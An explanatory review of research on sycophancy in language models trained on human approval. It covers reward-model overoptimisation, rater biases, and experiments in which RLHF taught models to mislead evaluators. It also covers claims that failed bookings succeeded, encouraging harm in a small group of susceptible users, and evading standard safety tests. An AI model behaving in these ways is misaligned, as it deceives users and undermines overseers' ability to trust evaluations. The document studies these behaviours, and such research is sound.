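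In simulations of the two examples, the agent switched behaviours where the theory predicted in every case for hidden errors and in all but four cases for long logs. When Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the training, it produced the best behaviour in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had not, though they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, no number of comparisons could reveal how much the rater would mind the agent being set to hide errors, because a successful installation looks the same either way.

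The method also requires developers to know what the rater believes about the unseen part, and they rarely do. A simpler solution is to let raters see more, for instance by paying for full inspection of some attempts. In theory, the problem would also disappear if raters knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. Their model may also understate the difficulty, because it leaves out systems that tell the rater how the work went.

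The argument extends to ordinary advice, such as the reply about the mole, which the user rates before any biopsy.

### Optimising too hard against a reward model

Both analyses assume that the reward model has learned raters' choices from unlimited data. A real reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes, and optimisation favours the answers it overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

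The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. Smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked the score that the gold model would have given. That score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller models' own scores continued to climb. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

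best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling does best at d = 2.5 and is back to its starting quality at d = 5.

Simple random error would not explain the fall in quality. If a reward model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality, half of every apparent gain would be real, and quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues infer that the errors must have a different distribution or be systematic.

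Larger reward models and more data raised the peak quality, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the best quality the model could reach at a given distance from its starting point, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the problem also occurs without a separate reward model. It studied methods that train the assistant directly on preference data, with GPT-4 judging the results. Quality again rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the formula's exact form is probably not significant.

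Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the formula. They show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They treat optimisation as choosing the best of many answers whose quality follows a bell curve. Comparing every pair in a set of answers takes so many comparisons that M of them can rank only about √(2M) answers, and the expected quality of the best answer rises very slowly as the set grows. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no reliable gain and risks making the answers worse.

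Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on M explained about 95–99% of the variation in peak quality, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels, though log M without the square root sometimes fitted just as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would increase the gain by only about 40%. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with reinforcement learning that changes the model itself.

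In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the textbook cited earlier, Lambert considers the problem unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. Developers can still limit the damage, for example by combining several reward models or by stopping training in time, though they need new ratings to judge when to stop.

These remedies do not address the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe. The gold model stands in for the raters, so a falling gold score means that the assistant is pleasing them less, whereas sycophancy can grow while the assistant pleases them more. Extra comparisons from the same raters make the reward model match their judgement more closely, including any preference for agreement.

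### Subordinates who report what the boss thinks

Economists studied a similar problem long before RLHF. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on that supervisor's subjective evaluation. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of a number they need to know, and an employee can work to get a better estimate. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

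This can work as long as the employee doesn't know what the boss thinks. The employee's best guess about the number is then also the best guess about the boss's estimate, so careful work and honest reporting are rewarded. It can go wrong when the employee can find out the boss's opinion. Suppose the employee's work suggests that a project will cost 100, the boss thinks 60, and the employee's estimate deserves twice the weight of the boss's. The best estimate combines what both of them know and is (2 × 100 + 60) / 3, or about 87. But the employee earns the most by reporting 60, which leaves out information the boss needed.

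The boss in this model wants the truth and does not like flattery. Pressure to conform arises only because the boss has nothing better than a personal opinion to check the report against. Raters who try to reward accuracy are in the same position when they cannot check an answer. In Shapira and colleagues' account, this is how a shared misconception enters the reward. A hired rater may not share the user's opinion, but when users rate the answers themselves, the prompt often contains the opinion that earns the reward.

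The Overcoming Bias post questions whether the model describes real offices. A boss who wanted honest work should hide any opinion until the report is in, yet bosses with yes men usually make their views clear. The post suggests that these bosses want visible agreement because their own superiors judge them by it. Users of an assistant have a more ordinary reason to reveal their views, since explaining a problem often involves stating them.

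The model no longer applies if the true number becomes known in time to affect pay. For an assistant, that would mean basing rewards on later outcomes or checkable results. Where this is impossible, Prendergast finds that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. The closest equivalent in RLHF is a low β, which limits the growth of sycophancy but also loses some of the improvements that ratings bring.

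Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms must choose between effort and truthful reporting. They show that a suitably designed contract can secure both, so the conflict depends on how the firm turns evaluations into pay. Rewarding an adviser's reputation can also encourage disagreement, according to Kim and Ryu in *Yes-Men and No-Men*. When only the adviser knows how good their information is, defying an instruction can make them appear talented. By the same logic, raters who took disagreement as a sign of competence could train an assistant to contradict users who are right.

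## Studies of preference data and other sources of agreement

If raters favour answers that agree with the user, the records of their choices should show it. Anthropic researchers found this preference in 2023, and many later papers repeated their explanation of sycophancy without retesting it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that the preference is weak and uneven, and that agreement also has other sources.

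### Early evidence from raters' choices

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first tested five assistants (two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2) and found four kinds of sycophancy. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem, argument or solution when users said they liked it or had written it. They gave up correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Their accuracy fell when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, by up to 27% for Llama 2. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

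All five had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A regression then estimated how much each feature counted:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

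Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in reward divided among named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

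Sharma and colleagues then used 266 misconceptions to compare answers that agreed with a user's mistake with answers that corrected it. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, because a reward model had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 rated them above corrections that gave no reasons 95% of the time, partly because it favored answers with explanations. When the corrections explained the mistake, it usually rated them higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the false answer higher 45% of the time.

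Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the corrections that came with explanations, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging other people's mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so their errors probably came from failing to spot falsehoods rather than from enjoying agreement with their own views.

Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Claude 2 gave more sycophantic feedback and repeated users' errors more often as its reinforcement learning progressed. But using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model made two of the three measured forms of sycophancy rarer. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed.

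### Separating warranted from inappropriate agreement

A preference for agreement does no harm when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, therefore separates warranted from inappropriate agreement. In one of its examples, a tenant whose landlord has ignored black mould for six months plans to ruin the landlord's ratings from several fake accounts. Sympathy about the mould is warranted, but endorsing the fake reviews would be inappropriate.

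Their grader is a language model. It labels each claim the user makes as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other types, then rates the response's agreeability on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Fixed rules then determine from the labels and the rating whether the agreement was inappropriate.

Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses by hand, and the grader matched their majority verdict on 92% of them. It also matched expert labels on 93% of another 99 responses. In all 24 disagreements in the first set, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and most of the researchers did not. The absolute rates it gives are therefore probably somewhat too high, though comparisons between conditions should be less affected.

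Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices, Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. The first four rows of the table show how often the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the alternative, and the resulting gap. The other rows give this gap for particular kinds of claim.

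| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

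On invalid moral claims, the gap is very large in Chatbot Arena, small in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment. A simple liking for flattery doesn't explain this variation, since it should make the gap large wherever the user is wrong. The Arena result fits the conjecture from the previous section that shared misconceptions matter most when people rate answers to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their topics, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

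Small differences between these groups mean little. The smallest groups that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report have just over 100 comparisons. If half of those are ties, chance can move the gap by about 14 points either way, so a gap of −2.3 may reflect no preference. Two other AI graders also found a positive overall gap in all three datasets, but any two graders agreed only 54–61% of the time on which answer in a pair was more agreeable. Three of the researchers also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest gap.

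The preference for inappropriate agreement is weaker still. The preferred answer was more likely than the rejected one to be the only answer that agreed inappropriately, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps are small partly because the two answers did not differ in this respect in at least 80% of pairs. When only one answer agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it about 58%, 55% and 50% of the time respectively. That is a real bias in the first two datasets, and by the amplification theorem, optimisation can enlarge a bias of this size.

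Raters also disliked being contradicted when they were right. When only one of the two answers wrongly challenged a valid claim, raters chose that answer about 41% of the time in HH-RLHF and 26% in Chatbot Arena. So some of the overall preference for agreeable answers is a reasonable dislike of bad corrections.

### Validation in advice, and agreement in the example answers

Advice often contains no claim that a grader can check. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the ELEPHANT benchmark, instead examines whether an answer protects the user's "face", a sociological term for the self-image a person wants to maintain. The researchers compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 advice queries from three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language. They were no more likely to accept the user's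 framing of the problem, or to suggest only ways of coping with it.

Yet the eight assistants that Cheng and colleagues tested accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, while people answering the same questions did so in 60%. If raters did not favour this behaviour, it probably came from something other than their preferences.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for sycophancy in the stages before preference training. They used three model families whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The base models already often accepted the user's framing. Emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply with supervised fine-tuning. On three sycophancy benchmarks, the fine-tuned models scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of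 the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

They also scored the training data. For each family, they found the pattern of internal activity that separates answers that agree with a user's stated opinion from answers that disagree, then measured how strongly each training example produced that pattern. Preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, so these data reward agreement too. But the example answers used in fine-tuning scored about as high on average, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them. In each family, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning.

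High-scoring examples were full of words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the pattern in the scores may partly reflect a cheerful tone. Counting examples may also understate the effect of preference training, which learns from the contrast between two answers. Other models, already trained on human preferences, wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so Yang and colleagues could not rule out that the new models learned raters' taste for agreement by imitating those examples.

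### Why the records cannot settle the cause

Agreeable answers may win for reasons other than agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models. If the more capable models are also warmer, the preferred answers will be more agreeable even when voters care only about quality. Sharma and colleagues' regression adjusts for 23 features as GPT-4 judged them, but not for any others.

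A preference for agreement in the data also does not determine what a model learns, since other rewarded features such as truthfulness may outweigh it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the further possibility that a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general. A model trained with it could then agree with people who are wrong, even if every human choice in the data was sensible. Sorting the data by validity would not reveal this, because the mistake arises when the reward model generalises.

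The public datasets may also differ from the private ones used to train commercial assistants. To measure the effect of preference data, researchers have to train models on different versions of the data and keep everything else the same.

### AI judges with well-meant instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a different source of reward, AI judges. They chose 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for each. They did not mention sycophancy in the request, but some of the criteria rewarded it. The social harmony criteria, for example, included an instruction to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

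The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, by reinforcement learning. For each value, one copy's judge favoured the value and another's favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately on 39.88% of test messages, and those trained towards the opposites did so on 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 points. The gap was 0.34 points at step 10 and was still growing at step 1,000. Copies trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89%, so about two points of the difference came from emphasising the values and one from suppressing them. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 5.98 points.

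Only the criteria differed within each pair, so this is evidence that they caused the difference. But the researchers had picked 20 values, out of about 3,600, that seemed likely to produce agreement. When they drew 20 at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that well-meant criteria can teach sycophancy, but not how often they do.

### What an assistant knows about the user

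Agreement can also increase after training has finished. Many assistants keep notes on a user and add them to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages. An AI wrote each message to tempt an assistant into endorsing an invented user's doubtful claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

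A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics and science slightly reduced agreement. Long personal conversations raised agreement by about two points, even when they were with a different user. The user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. The invented users state their preferences more plainly than real people do, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. The test contained no valid claims, so it cannot show whether profiles make models agree more with users who are right.

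Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations from 38 US students, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, rewritten from posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest any fault on the writer's part.

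Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The full conversations had much smaller effects on the first three models, of 12, 2 and 4 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. Unrelated AI-written conversations also raised the rate for two models, so some of the increase is unrelated to the user.

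The students also rated political explanations. Explanations that the model wrote with access to a student's conversations matched that student's views more closely only when the model could work out what those views were.

### Deference to sources other than the user

A rival explanation is that some sycophancy is a failure of a generally useful ability. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, point out that models have to revise their answers when a conversation supplies new information. A user's opinion is also information, and models may give it too much weight.

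One study used multiple-choice questions that four recent models, two GPT-5.6 models and two from the Claude 5 series, had answered correctly. It added a sentence endorsing a wrong option and varied the source of the endorsement. Models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. They also adopted it more often when the prompt said the source had been more accurate. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly chose the source's answer.

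A model can be right to defer to a reliable source. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives its own answer an 80% chance and another option 10%. A source then names the other option. If the source is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, Bayes' rule raises that option's probability from 10% to 90%, and the model should switch. If the source is right only 20% of the time, the probability rises to 20%, and the model should keep its own answer, which still has a 71% chance. A model fails when it treats an unsupported opinion as if it came from the more reliable source.

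Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would see it and score it for accuracy. The user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount in both cases. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood the difference and could act on it.

This is evidence against the idea that models agree because they expect the user to be watching. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that training for approval causes the agreement, because RLHF can make agreement a habit that may persist even when no user is watching.

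There may also be an effect specific to the user, since models in the experiments followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a friend or "someone else". Both accounts could therefore be true. Updating on context would explain why a model sometimes agrees with false claims before preference training, and raters' approval could then make that agreement more common. The amplification theorem takes the starting rate of agreement as given, so it is compatible with any explanation of that rate.

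Updating explains flattery less well. A user's statement "I wrote this poem" is almost no evidence of how good the poem is, yet the assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested praised poems more when users said they had written them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that praise for users' work, or validation in personal matters, relies on the same internal mechanism as deference on facts.

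On questions of fact, the researchers found considerable overlap between sycophancy and deference to reliable sources. In each of two small open models, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported giving way to users. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but also became less willing to accept correct information from reliable sources. When the researchers chose weights using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third were the same as before.

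The larger models show a similar trade-off. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But in a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 followed a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A developer who measured only deference to users would rank Opus 5 far ahead and miss how often it ignored good corrections.

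All of these models had already been through preference training. A more direct test would compare the same model before and after that training, measuring how much more readily it accepts a claim from the user than from a stranger. That difference should grow if raters' approval is responsible, but deference to both should rise together if preference training only makes models more responsive to context.

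## Experiments that train models on human approval

Researchers can test the effect of training on human approval by comparing a model before and after that training. Perez, Ringer and colleagues made the first large comparison in 2022, using questions written by language models to measure sycophancy in Anthropic's models with and without RLHF. The models tended to confirm users' beliefs, and there was some evidence that RLHF contributed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider it unclear how much of the tendency came from pretraining. Later experiments have also measured whether answers become more accurate as people like them more.

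### Approval and correctness on difficult tasks

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of pleasing people with being right. The researchers chose two tasks with known answers so they could measure both how often outputs were correct and how often people judged them correct.

In the reading task, a model was given a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, along with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on 531 example answers, then applied reinforcement learning with one of two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the other on the public's votes in Chatbot Arena.

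In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote solutions to problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. A program computed this reward, but the reward's correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

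People then judged outputs from before and after the reinforcement learning, on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer, too little time to read the whole passage. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges did not know which model had produced an output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

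| | Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs accepted as right, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted as right, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts of either kind, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken verdicts of either kind, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

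Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. In the first case, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. Evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it, so carelessness does not explain these results.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to find. Before reinforcement learning, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently, and its invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading it. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed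 58.3% of the full set, and evaluators could easily see its error.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for choosing the right answer in the reading task or passing all the tests in the programming task. On a random sample of 160 of the 250 questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted also grew much less than under the original rewards. A developer who used human approval to choose between the two kinds of training would therefore have picked the one that produced less accurate models.

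The control also has a drawback. The reward in the reading task ignored the argument, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. An assistant trained this way might be right more often and still fail to persuade anyone. This problem did not arise in the programming task, where evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

### A dispute about the reading experiment

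Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the setup produced much of this effect. They found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before it was given to the model. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Because the model usually couldn't find the answer and the reward models couldn't check it, the model could increase its reward more by sounding convincing than by being accurate.

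When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with roughly the original setup and the Chatbot Arena type of reward, they got a similar result, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. The model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

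They also tried the newer model and prompts with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the story, though the change of model or prompts must have stopped accuracy from falling.

This is evidence that training on a model of human preferences can improve accuracy when the judge has the relevant information. The InstructGPT results on tasks with a source text also suggest this, and Lang and colleagues' theory of raters who see only part of the work would predict that this information makes a difference.

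In their rerun, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the original study's human evaluation, and they tried only one of its two reward models for the reading task. Each run took eight specialised processors about three days, which limited how many variations they could try. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. This might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they did not retrain a programming model to test this.

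Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long document either. That is true of some rating work, but it does not explain why the model was also shown so little of the story. A developer training an assistant to answer questions about documents would normally give it the document. The reading experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It is better evidence about what happens when a judge rewards arguments it can't check, and people did accept more of the resulting errors.

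The control with true answers also suggests that the model could improve at the reading task. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model still became more accurate, perhaps by using the minority of stories that contained the answer or clues in the wording of the options.

### Claims that ignore what the assistant knows

Training could make a model's answers less accurate by damaging its knowledge or by making it less likely to report what it knows. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced with indifference to the truth.

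In their main experiment, a customer in a simulated shop sees only the prices and wants a product with a particular feature. The assistant has a table that shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the entry blank. The researchers used 1,200 scenarios, each in all three versions, and another language model classified what the assistant claimed. They tested models from their group's earlier work before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The figures below are for Llama-3-8b, which has 8 billion parameters.

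| What the assistant's table says | Assistant claims the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

RLHF made the assistant slightly better at recommending products that did have the feature, and much worse in the other two cases. In the middle row, the assistant had no information but usually answered yes, which is a simple form of overconfidence. During this training, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

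To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between that probability and the claim the model made to the customer. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs. (It is also near 0 for a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs, so the sign of r has to be checked too.) An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

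The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, and that this change was greater than any increase in its confusion about what was true. The index is less informative about why the model changed. A model that habitually says yes will usually have a high index because its claims hardly vary, even though it may not be generally indifferent to truth.

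The effect was much smaller outside the shop. The researchers used an AI judge to count four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and "paltering" (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). In the shop, these became 27 to 58 percentage points more common after RLHF. The increases were 8 to 10 points across 2,400 scenarios involving 100 other assistant roles, and 4 to 10 points on political questions. These categories are also hard to apply. The AI judge matched the majority of human labelers 70–90% of the time, but individual labelers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

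Buyers' choices give a more concrete measure of harm. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after it, on the study's scale of how well the purchase served the buyer. The buyer cannot see the missing feature when rating the conversation, and the same group has proposed collecting feedback with the benefit of hindsight instead.

### Users who reward harmful answers

Developers can also train an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its own users. Williams and colleagues studied what could go wrong, using simulated users so that no real person received harmful advice.

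They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant that had already been through safety training. It talked with simulated users, played by another copy of the same model or by GPT-4o-mini, who gave its replies good or bad ratings. The researchers trained the assistant on especially good and bad conversations, then repeated the process with the updated assistant. The conversations began from about 128,000 different starting points and covered four situations:

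- A user in a therapy-like chat wants encouragement for something harmful, such as taking drugs.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own opinion.

At first, the assistant behaved acceptably in almost all conversations that gave it an incentive to cause harm. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging violence and drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the dangers of risky choices, and agreeing with extreme political opinions. The amplification formula allows a shift this large when optimisation is strong.

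Few real people would praise a therapist for encouraging drug use, so in a second experiment Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users respond well to such replies. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

As a simplified example, suppose that 2% of users approve only of harmful replies and the other 98% approve only of good ones. An assistant that gives everyone good replies gets approval in 98% of conversations, and one that gives everyone harmful replies gets it in 2%. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the replies it approves of gets approval in every conversation. That is only two percentage points better than always giving good replies, but training on approval still favours it.

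In the experiment, the assistant distinguished the groups by personal details in the conversation. The descriptions of susceptible users often implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed these hints. Hired raters are harder to target this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

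Selective behaviour is also hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the assistants trained on user feedback often scored about the same as before. When only 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the scores did not change. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could falsely reassure developers.

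Another remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to talking users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

The results were similar with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they describe the feedback from users considering a risky choice as unrealistic. The study therefore shows how such feedback affects a model in training, but not how often real users give it. Carroll, who co-led this study and also worked on the critique of Wen and colleagues, thinks the danger from user feedback is real. The critique is directed at treating the reading experiment as a measure of how large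 the danger is with hired raters.

### Training models to sound warm

Training on approval might also affect accuracy indirectly, by teaching models a manner that people like. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer manner alone causes more errors. They trained the models by imitation, without ratings or a reward model.

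The researchers took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five assistants on the rewritten conversations. These were GPT-4o itself and four open models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen series, with between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 points on general knowledge.

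The difference grew when the user mentioned feeling sad, with the warm models making 11.9 points more errors than the originals. It also grew, to 11 points, when the user suggested a wrong answer, but shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. A general loss of knowledge would not easily explain why the size of the effect depends on the user's feelings.

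Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks to see whether something other than warmth was responsible:

- **Lost ability.** Warm and original models did about equally well on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- **Weaker safeguards.** The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.
- **Shorter answers.** Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 7.0 points.
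- **Fine-tuning itself.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

The cold-style control is the most informative because it used the same questions and a similar training procedure. It shows that fine-tuning on rewritten conversations does not necessarily make a model less accurate. But the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth. The researchers compared only a sample of 50 rewritten replies with the originals, so they could have missed subtle changes in the rest, such as dropped qualifications.

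Instructing three of the models to be warm, with no extra training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Developers may therefore be able to make an assistant friendlier while losing less accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of people who disagree warmly but honestly, such as skilled therapists, but they have not yet tested this.

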